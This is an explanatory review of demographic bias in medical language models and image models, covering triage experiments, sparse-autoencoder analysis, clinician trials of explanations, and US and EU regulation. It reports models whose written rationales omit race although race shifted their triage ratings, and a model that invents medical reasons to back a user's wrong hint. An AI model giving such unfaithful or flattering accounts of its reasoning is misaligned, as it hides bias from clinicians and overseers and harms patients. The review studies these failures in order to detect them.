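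An accuracy check would not have revealed the gap. On the 60 cases with a reference rating, the average error for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.034 levels in any model. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that each model is equally competent for both groups and differs only in the care it assigns them. However, the two versions got the same rating in about nine in ten cases, so their accuracy could hardly have differed much.

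### Why discussion did not remove the gap

One case in the study was a man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a procedure. When the notes described him as white, all five copies of Qwen3 rated him level 3. When the notes described him as Black, three copies rated him 2 and two rated him 3. The two that chose 3 then read the others' answers and changed to 2. Both teams ended up unanimous, and someone who read only one of the discussions would not have seen anything wrong.

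The researchers tried to correct the final step by adding an instruction to ignore race, or by removing race from its input. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 levels, because the five ratings combined in that step already differed. Instructing every copy to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. This instruction may draw the model's attention to race, but the study did not test this.

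The method that worked best gave each of the five copies a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or with no race stated. When all five could read each other's answers, the gap between the copies that read the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94%. Copies that read each other's answers tend to agree, so this reduction is less impressive than it sounds. A simpler remedy was to remove race from the text that every copy reads, which necessarily makes the decision identical for all groups. Accuracy stayed about the same.

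Removing the word works in this experiment because the versions differ only in that word, but real notes contain other clues. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such clues, each worded both positively and negatively, and reports that they led to discriminatory triage.

### Labels that carry stigma

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas measured harm against what later happened to patients. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (UT Southwestern, 2026) reports that the researchers paired emergency patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival and asked three open models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate. With neutral records, all three models scored well above chance. The researchers then added a detail to the records, such as a psychiatric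 history, and checked whether the choice changed.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports on 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising wording had this effect more often than neutral wording in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

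Wording may not account for all of that difference. One of the pairs was "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which describe different medical situations, so a model could reasonably treat them differently. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes shifts language models towards less aggressive care, and that changing the prompt is not enough to prevent this.

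In the Texas study, race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shifts. This result and the apparently contradictory results on triage teams can both be true, because the Texas study counted harm when an added detail made a model pass over the patient who later deteriorated. If the word "Black" makes a model rate that patient as more urgent, the model will choose the right patient more often, and the study will not count that as harm.

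Stigmatising details can also create a racial disparity when race itself has no effect. If doctors write "frequent visitor" more often in the records of one group, a model that lowers priority in response to the phrase will disadvantage that group. A test that changes only the patient's race would not detect this.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions race

A chain of thought is the written reasoning that a language model produces with its answer. It is faithful if it reports the factors that determined the answer. Suppose a model refuses a strong painkiller to a Black patient, and its chain of thought cites his history of substance use. If the model offers the drug to a white patient with the same history, the explanation is unfaithful. The history may well have influenced both answers, but it cannot explain why they differ.

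Written reasoning can make a model fairer without being faithful. Writing out the symptoms might focus the model on them and weaken the effect of race, even if the model would leave race out of the text when it did affect the diagnosis. Horiuchi and colleagues measured only whether the final diagnoses were correct, so their result for chain-of-thought prompting gives no evidence that doctors can rely on the reasoning to reveal bias.

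Wang and colleagues reran one type of team with Qwen3 and Mistral and asked for a written rationale with every answer. The final rating differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 rationales behind those ratings mentioned race. The researchers also searched for indirect terms such as "background" and "cultural" and found only medical uses, such as laboratory cultures.

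The models answered with some randomness, so some of the 62 differences may have had nothing to do with race. But random differences should make each version the more urgent one about equally often. If every difference was one level, the reported average gaps imply that the models rated the Black version more urgent in about 52 pairs and the white version more urgent in about 10, so race seems to have mattered in many of these cases.

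Only 12 of the 23,021 rationales mentioned a demographic attribute. Four repeated the description of the patient, and eight cited race as a risk factor for disease. None of the 12 came from a pair with different final ratings, so a reviewer who searched the rationales for race would have missed every case in which the decision changed.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a disparity can arise during a team's discussion but be absent from its final decision. With one pattern of communication, Qwen3's recommendations for scans changed after the first round in ten cases, and all ten changes favoured men. The final decisions showed no difference between the sexes. This is weak evidence because the researchers selected the ten cases for having changed and tested only one model.

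### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's internal numbers may contain information about a patient's race even when its written reasoning doesn't mention it. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of a few thousand numbers, which it updates in every layer. It spreads each concept over many of these numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries are called latents, and researchers hope that each stands for a single concept. An encoder turns the original numbers h into latents f, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them. *SteerRM* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in other language models, gives the training objective as:

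loss = ‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + … )

The first term is the squared error in the rebuilt numbers. The second is a penalty for every active latent, proportional to how strongly it is active. If λ is 0.1, activating a latent at a strength of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.05, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than that. Training therefore favours latents that each reduce the error a lot when they are active.

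The autoencoder learns its latents without a preset list of concepts. Researchers interpret each latent afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. In principle, this could reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected.

### A latent that responds to race, cocaine and prison

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to two small Google language models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (about 2 and 9 billion parameters). They used existing autoencoders with roughly 16,000 latents for a middle layer of each model.

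The published descriptions of the latents were unreliable for medical text. One latent, described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Another, described as being about highway development, responded to words such as "bypass". The researchers had a larger language model write new descriptions based on clinical notes. Without these, someone checking the latents for signs of bias could easily have misinterpreted them.

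To find latents related to race, the researchers ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through each model and recorded every latent's highest activation in each summary. They then trained a probe to predict the patient's race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive latent was one for African American ethnicity. Its activation alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

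Explicit mentions could still account for much of this if doctors name race mainly for Black patients. If a tenth of the patients were Black and all the mentions were in their summaries, race would appear in 43% of Black patients' summaries and in no others. Looking for these mentions would then identify Black patients with an AUROC of about 0.7.

More importantly, the passages that activated the latent showed that it responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to mentions of cocaine use, prison, gunshot wounds and a fight with the police. The autoencoder revealed these associations even though the researchers had not labelled them in the data.

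This could mean that the model connects Black patients with drugs and violence. It could also mean that the latent mixes several concepts, and the probe may have picked it for that reason. When most summaries don't mention race, a latent that also responds to anything recorded more often for Black patients will predict race better than one that responds only to race.

### Turning the latent up

To see whether the latent affects what the model writes, Ahsan and Wallace amplified it, which is called steering. They increased the race latent r at each token and turned the latents back into the model's internal numbers:

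new f_r = f_r + α × f_max

Here f_max is the strongest activation of any latent for that input, and α sets the steering strength. The researchers gave the model 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked it to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why.

| Model | Change in the share of "yes" answers, Black latent | Change, white latent | Outputs that stated the steered race (Black; white) |
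| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.51 | −0.01 | 100%; 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.80 | +0.09 | 78%; 100% |

Amplifying the Black latent led the models to judge more patients to be at risk of becoming belligerent. The share rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. In one example, the smaller model first answered that the note did not mention race and gave no sign of such a risk. With the latent amplified, it described the patient as African American, answered "yes", and cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

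Ahsan and Wallace searched the models' reasoning for terms such as "African", "Black" and "racial" and found none. The models often stated the patient's race at the start, because the prompt asked for it, but they never gave it as a reason.

This shows that the latent affects the answers and that the explanations leave out something important. It is less certain that the missing factor is race. The same latent responds to prison and gunshot wounds, so amplifying it may have introduced the idea of violence directly. The paper's claim that the experiment manipulates only race seems too strong. The white latent is an imperfect control because it came from a later layer. In the middle layer, the candidates responded to any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

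The size of the effect is also weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. The researchers chose α by testing a range of values on 100 other summaries for a high share of "yes" answers relative to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. This method favors a strong effect. No hospital amplifies a latent in this way, and a simpler test would be to write "African-American" in the note and ask the same question.

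The prompt asked for the answer before the reasons, so the reasoning could not have influenced the answer. A model that reasons before answering might mention race more often, but it might also leave race out.

### Turning the latent off

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to remove the bias by setting race latents to zero (ablation). They first asked the models to invent short descriptions of patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these invented patients who were Black.

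| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Black latent set to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation worked better than the instruction for all three conditions. But an invented patient has no medical history, so the model has little to use except stereotypes and statistics.

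The researchers then used more realistic tasks. They gave the models summaries of real patients' hospital stays, edited to describe the patient as Black or white, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of the three conditions. They also used Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which every patient should get pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace argue that race should not affect the answers about risk, even though uterine fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common in Black women, because the task was to judge risk from the patient's own history.

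The researchers measured how strongly the model leans towards "yes" by subtracting its internal score (logit) for "no" from its score for "yes". The racial gap is this lean for the Black version minus the lean for the white version. The fourth column converts the gap into a probability, assuming the white version has a 50% chance of a "yes". The last column shows how much the lean itself fell when the researchers set all the race latents to zero (seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one).

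| Task | Model | Racial gap | Chance of "yes" for the Black version | Fall in overall lean after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 54% | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 54% | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 62% | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 54% | 0.01% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 45% | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant, but not all of them disadvantaged Black patients. The smaller model was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients than for white patients, and the larger one was less likely to. Two models from the same family can therefore be biased in opposite directions on the same cases.

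Ablation had very little effect on the overall answer (the 2.9% in the table) or on the racial gap, which could in theory change a lot even when the overall answer does not. The gap shrank by about 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and stayed the same in the other three tasks. Setting race latents to zero in five layers at once was no more effective, and the largest change was 3.0%.

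A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better, and significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks. For cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, and the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients instead. A similar instruction usually made matters worse in the triage teams. This suggests that developers need to test such an instruction on each model and task before relying on it.

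### Where models store sex and race

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in a few latents when the task is simple, but mix it with medical concepts when the task is realistic. Removing the race latents would then leave the mixed ones in place, and removing those too could make the diagnosis less accurate. They also point out that an interpretability tool is of limited use if someone has to work out whether each medical concept is a proxy for race.

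*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, an earlier paper by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), gives this some support. They used activation patching on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts, such as one about a man and one about a woman, and copy the internal numbers from one place in the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first, that place carries the information that differs between the texts.

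Information about sex was concentrated in the parts of the middle layers that process one token at a time, and the researchers could reliably change it by patching those parts. Information about race was spread over more tokens and layers. This fits the weak results of ablation, since removing race from one layer may leave copies elsewhere.

But there are possible explanations other than entanglement. Ahsan and Wallace chose which latents to ablate mainly by their descriptions, so they might have missed one with a medical description that carried most of the racial gap. Information can also pass through the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Similarly, after sex was erased from chest X-ray features, a more flexible probe could still recover it.

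In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller compared choosing latents in Gemma-2-9B by their effect on the output with choosing them by correlation. Removing the latents chosen by effect reduced stereotypes about which races and sexes have which professions, and the model could still recognise the groups associated with names. Choosing latents by effect might also work better on clinical notes, although matching people to professions is more like writing a fictional patient case than assessing a real patient.

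### Larger models

Evidence from larger models is limited. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. It activated on mentions of Black patients and also on mentions of cocaine, prison and armed robbery, so the association is not unique to the Gemma models. They did not report steering or ablating this latent.

In *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz used sparse autoencoders on the medical model MedGemma-27B. They studied a different problem, in which the model invents medical reasons to justify a wrong hint from the user. They found that many parts of the model contribute to this behaviour, so it would be hard to remove by switching off a few latents. Their results do not show whether the same is true of race in that model.

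Researchers outside the companies that make GPT-5 and Claude cannot apply these methods to those models, because the methods require access to a model's internal numbers. A hospital that uses such a model can still run demographic swaps on its own cases. The swaps would reveal an effect of stated race or sex even when neither appears in the model's written reasoning, but they would not reveal which other details in the notes act as proxies for race or sex.

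## Whether explanations help clinicians and regulators catch a biased model

An explanation protects patients only if a reader notices the problem and overrules the model. Regulators and developers have often assumed that doctors will do this. Researchers have tested the assumption in several experiments, mostly with heat maps or written reasoning. Their results matter for a long-running dispute about whether the law should require explanations.

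### A trial with models biased on purpose

The best-known test is a randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states for an online survey. Each participant reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the participant judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause, and the three judgements counted separately.

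The first two patients came without any advice from a model, which gave a baseline. The next six came with a model's estimate for each disease. A reasonably accurate model made the estimates for three of these patients, and a biased one made them for the other three. The ninth patient came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half of the participants (226) also saw heat maps of the regions that most influenced the models.

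The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia model, and it gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, which are less dense in old people, instead of the lungs.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline (points) | 95% confidence interval |
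| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Participants made nine judgements with biased advice, so a fall of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake per person. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

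### Why the heat maps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the maps were meant to be obvious because the biased models focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. She had assumed that participants would notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

Her explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heat map is and what a particular map implies. When a model is estimating the patient's age, the map may show only a bright patch over the collarbones. The clinician has to notice that the patch is in the wrong place, conclude that the model is at fault rather than the map, and discard a prediction that may have seemed plausible. Maps from models that work properly are often blurry and extend past the edges of the lungs, so a map in the wrong place may not look alarming. The trial did not test which of these steps failed.

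A bias is also a pattern across many patients, but a heat map explains one prediction at a time. A high pneumonia score for an 85-year-old who is struggling to breathe isn't odd by itself. The fault becomes clear when somebody compares 50 patients and sees that the score follows age instead of illness. Participants saw only three biased predictions, mixed with three sound ones, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

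The result fits the earlier experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heat maps made people only mildly doubtful about a faulty dog-breed model. The new result is more relevant to hospitals because the participants were clinicians doing a medical task.

Heat maps may still help against bias, because the trial's data are compatible with a benefit of up to 7.2 points, which would undo more than half of the harm. Participants were answering a web survey, with no real patient at risk, and their median age was 34. They were not radiologists, who might have read the maps better. The researchers tested only heat maps, not other kinds of explanation.

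The biased advice mainly lowered specificity, so participants more often diagnosed diseases that patients did not have. The main worry about chest X-ray models is the opposite error, labelling ill patients as healthy. To catch that error, a doctor would have to distrust a reassuring result, and the trial provides less evidence about how often doctors would do so.

### Written reasoning for radiologists

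Doctors might do better with explanations in words. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 quiz cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without help. The other three received GPT-4's uncorrected answers, each in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

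| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without help (points) | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

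Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the model's errors, which is true in comparison with the ranked list. The list seems to have made radiologists less willing to look beyond its five options. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong ones about as often as those who read the reasoning. Much of the advantage of the chain of thought probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists being at least as likely to accept its correct answers.

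An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the chain of thought, but the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. That restriction also removed the cases where the format was most likely to matter. The 30% figure is rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the 20 cases with a chain of thought.

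These were ordinary diagnostic errors. A radiologist can reject a chain of thought that misdescribes a scan because the mistake appears in the text. But the reasoning behind the triage ratings that Wang and colleagues studied left out race, and a doctor cannot correct for a factor that the reasoning omits.

### Advice on a white man or a Black woman

Only one of the newer trials compared patients from different groups. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US doctors a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart disease. Half saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, both reading the same script. The doctors answered four questions about urgency, risk and treatment. After each answer, they consulted GPT-4 and could revise what they had said. They read a prepared response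 for the first two questions and could ask GPT-4 anything for the last two.

The doctors' average score rose from 47% to 65% for the white man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman. Both groups improved by about 18 points, and Goh and colleagues conclude that the advice neither introduced nor worsened demographic bias.

That conclusion is reasonable for this case but does not generalize far. The trial used one script and 25 doctors per patient, so it could have missed a moderate difference in how much the two groups improved. The patients differed in both race and sex, so the effects of the two could have cancelled out. More importantly, the two groups improved similarly after receiving the same prepared advice, and the researchers had checked that GPT-4's suggestions for this case did not vary with race or sex. The trial therefore did not test how doctors respond to biased advice, which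 was the question in Jabbour's study.

The advice also left the existing gap almost unchanged. Doctors' scores were 0.62 points higher (out of 4) for the Black woman before the advice and 0.60 points higher after it. An earlier study with the same videos had found a bias in the opposite direction. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them on a video call.

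### Fifty-one studies of explanations for medical images

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image models. Most of the studies used attribution maps. The table shows how many of the studies that directly measured an outcome found a positive effect.

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive effect |
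| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 2 (33%) |

Clinicians like explanations, but there is little evidence that explanations protect patients from a faulty model. Both studies that found a safety benefit used explanations designed to make doctors hesitate, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. Two studies had negative results. In one, clinicians followed the model 86% of the time even on cases where it was deliberately made to give wrong answers. In the other, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Of the two remaining studies, one found no effect and the other had mixed results.

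Some of the positive results on diagnosis may also come from the model's prediction rather than the explanation. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In the only study that used a model during live care, 45 emergency doctors received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

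About 60% of the studies were at high risk of bias in the statistical sense, often because they involved so few people; the median was ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues did not track fairness between groups of patients as an outcome.

More trust can widen a disparity even if it improves care on average. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in Group A and 70% in Group B, and doctors working alone are right for 75% in both. If doctors follow the model a share f of the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise use their own judgement, their accuracy is:

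accuracy = f × (model's accuracy) + (1 − f) × 75%

Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients in Group A and 70% in Group B, while doctors working alone are right for 75% of each group. If doctors follow the model 80% of the time, whether or not it is right, they are right for 87% of Group A and 71% of Group B. If explanations lead them to follow it 90% of the time, accuracy rises to 88.5% in Group A and falls to 70.5% in Group B, so the gap grows from 16 percentage points to 18. A study that reported only the average for two equally large groups would show accuracy improving by half a point. In this example, explanations help Group B only if they make doctors more selective about when to follow the model.

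### The case for validation first

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam gave the best-known argument against relying on explanations when making decisions for individual patients. Because a heat map does not show why a region mattered, the viewer has to guess, and people tend to guess that the model found what they would have looked for themselves. A plausible map can therefore reassure a doctor without providing any evidence that the prediction is right.

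"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" advises developers to test models rigorously on their own data and at other hospitals instead of depending on explanations, and warns against requiring explanations for clinical use. For bias, this means measuring errors in each group before anyone relies on the model. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is only partly understood, because trials have shown what they do.

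Jabbour's trial supports this position, and she drew a similar lesson from it. She told The Hospitalist that researchers should validate models carefully to find biased behaviour before deployment. Some advice to clinicians now follows the same approach. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions to ask before trusting a clinical AI tool. They cover its performance in subgroups, how its developers defined the label and what happens when it is wrong, but not whether it explains its outputs.

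Validation by group has its own difficulties. Biased labels can hide a model's mistakes, and small groups are another problem. To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about this many ill patients from the group:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

For an underdiagnosis rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is about 246 patients with the disease. If 10% of the group has the disease, the hospital needs records from about 2,460 group members. If the group makes up 5% of all patients, it needs about 49,000 records in total. A large health system can collect that many for one group and one common disease, but a small hospital often can't. Most hospitals will have too few records for young Hispanic women or patients with a rare disease. Hospitals without enough records have to pool data or depend on the developer's results, which may not hold for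 their own patients.

### The case for explanations

Debugging is the strongest reason for wanting explanations. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of variables that nobody had selected in advance. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted death. The model could do well in any test on that hospital's records and then make errors if the pattern of visits changed. It might also underestimate the risk to dying patients who have no religion or whose clergy do not visit. The networks that recognised COVID-19 partly from the lettering on X-rays are similar.

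An advocate of validation can accept all of this, because the faults were found by researchers who had time, data and the means to alter the images and rerun the model. Their findings are a reason for developers to use explanation tools before release. Ghassemi and colleagues object to a different use, which is justifying a prediction for a single patient. The priest's visit was also easy to recognise because it was a named variable, unlike a race signal in an X-ray.

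Defenders of explanations reply that validation shows that a gap exists but not what to change. A gap caused by sparse records needs a different remedy from one caused by a shortcut, and without some way to look inside the model or alter its inputs, a developer has to guess the cause.

Explanations serve a different purpose for patients, who may use them to decide whether to consent or to contest a decision. Someone whom an algorithm has turned down for a care programme can dispute the decision only if she knows what it depended on. Suppose she learns that the programme selects patients by predicted cost, and that her prediction is low because she had few appointments last year. She can reply that she had no transport to the clinic. Knowing that the algorithm is accurate for 85% of people would not help her make that argument.

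The usual objection to explaining an algorithm's decision to a patient it has turned down is that a wrong explanation is worse for her than none. If the explanation in her letter came from a tool that only approximates the model, she might spend her appeal disputing a factor that made no difference. She also cannot tell from her own letter whether the algorithm turns down people like her more often, because that requires other people's results.

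Both replies are partly right, and they disagree less than they seem to. She needed to know the label, the inputs and how the inputs affected her score. A developer can state the label and inputs for any model, however opaque. For records with named inputs, a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends would also show exactly how those inputs affected the score. Image models are the hardest case, because nobody can yet reliably explain to a patient why her scan got its score.

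### What the rules require in December 2026

Regulators have not settled on either approach. The table shows what the main US and EU rules ask for.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Explanations of outputs | Results by patient group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1557 (US) | In force | Not required | Not required |
| Transparency rule for health record software (US) | Removal takes effect within weeks | Not required | Fairness measures required |
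| FDA guidance (US) | Not binding | Encouraged | Recommended in a 2025 draft |
| EU AI Act, for medical devices | Main duties not yet applicable | Required where applicable | Required where appropriate |

**Anti-discrimination law.** Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The 2024 rule under this section covers paper scores and formulas as well as AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024).

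Hospitals have a duty to look for risky tools only among those that take an attribute such as race as an input, so the duty doesn't cover a chest X-ray model that infers race. But the Code of Federal Regulations also bans discrimination through the use of decision tools generally, whatever their inputs. A hospital could therefore break the rule with a model it had no specific duty to examine. Comparing the model's results across groups is the obvious way to find out, although the regulation does not require it.

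The October 2025 court ruling struck down provisions that had widened the definition of sex discrimination, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers. The ruling did not concern decision tools.

A rule change under another law may matter more. In July 2026 HHS, the US health department, ended liability for "disparate impact" under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. A policy has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate, as do most of the biased models in the research literature, including the algorithm that used cost as its label. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates intentional discrimination. Section 1557 is a separate law, but it takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so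 the change could also make it harder to use a gap in error rates against a hospital under Section 1557.

Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, the population it is meant for, the data it learned from, its known risks, and how its developers validated it. The regulation also requires the software to disclose whether the tool uses attributes such as race and sex as inputs, and to give measures of its validity and fairness in test data. These facts describe the model as a whole, and the rule does not require an explanation of any single prediction. Of the US rules, this one came closest to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend.

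The final rule known as HTI-5 will soon eliminate these "model cards", Pennic reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The government aims to make certification easier and cheaper for developers, according to Vaidya in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). The official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on October 28. Most of it takes effect on December 27, and the rest on January 1, 2027.

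Developers may still publish this information voluntarily, but hospitals will lose a standard source of it. Nong and colleagues found that many hospitals do not check their own models for bias.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical models as medical devices. US law exempts some decision software on several conditions, including that the software does not analyse medical images and that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. The review condition gives developers a reason to provide explanations. According to the University of Michigan, the FDA has also called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

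Jabbour's trial casts doubt on the assumption behind this policy, that clinicians who can see a model's reasoning will catch its mistakes. The trial is only indirect evidence about the exemption, because its models read X-rays and could never have qualified. For models that count as devices, a draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers report performance broken down by attributes such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but a developer who ignores it may find approval harder to get.

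The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both kinds of evidence, with qualifications. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Developers of high-risk devices must examine the training data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. The instructions must include, "when appropriate", the device's performance for specific groups and, "where applicable", information that helps users explain its output. Developers must also design the device so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which could make audits easier in countries that restrict the collection of such data.

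A separate article gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. These include emergency triage systems and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health services, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Under this article, a patient might therefore have a right to an explanation of her place in the emergency queue but not of a missed finding on her X-ray.

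Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed systems and in August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices under either timetable. Whether they already apply to triage systems depends on the postponement.

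Hospitals can also demand evidence themselves when they buy a model. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) offers sample contract clauses and a checklist for auditing a product before purchase, and considers how well this approach would work as federal requirements shrink. A large health system can make results for each patient group a condition of the sale, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and too few patients to produce those results itself.
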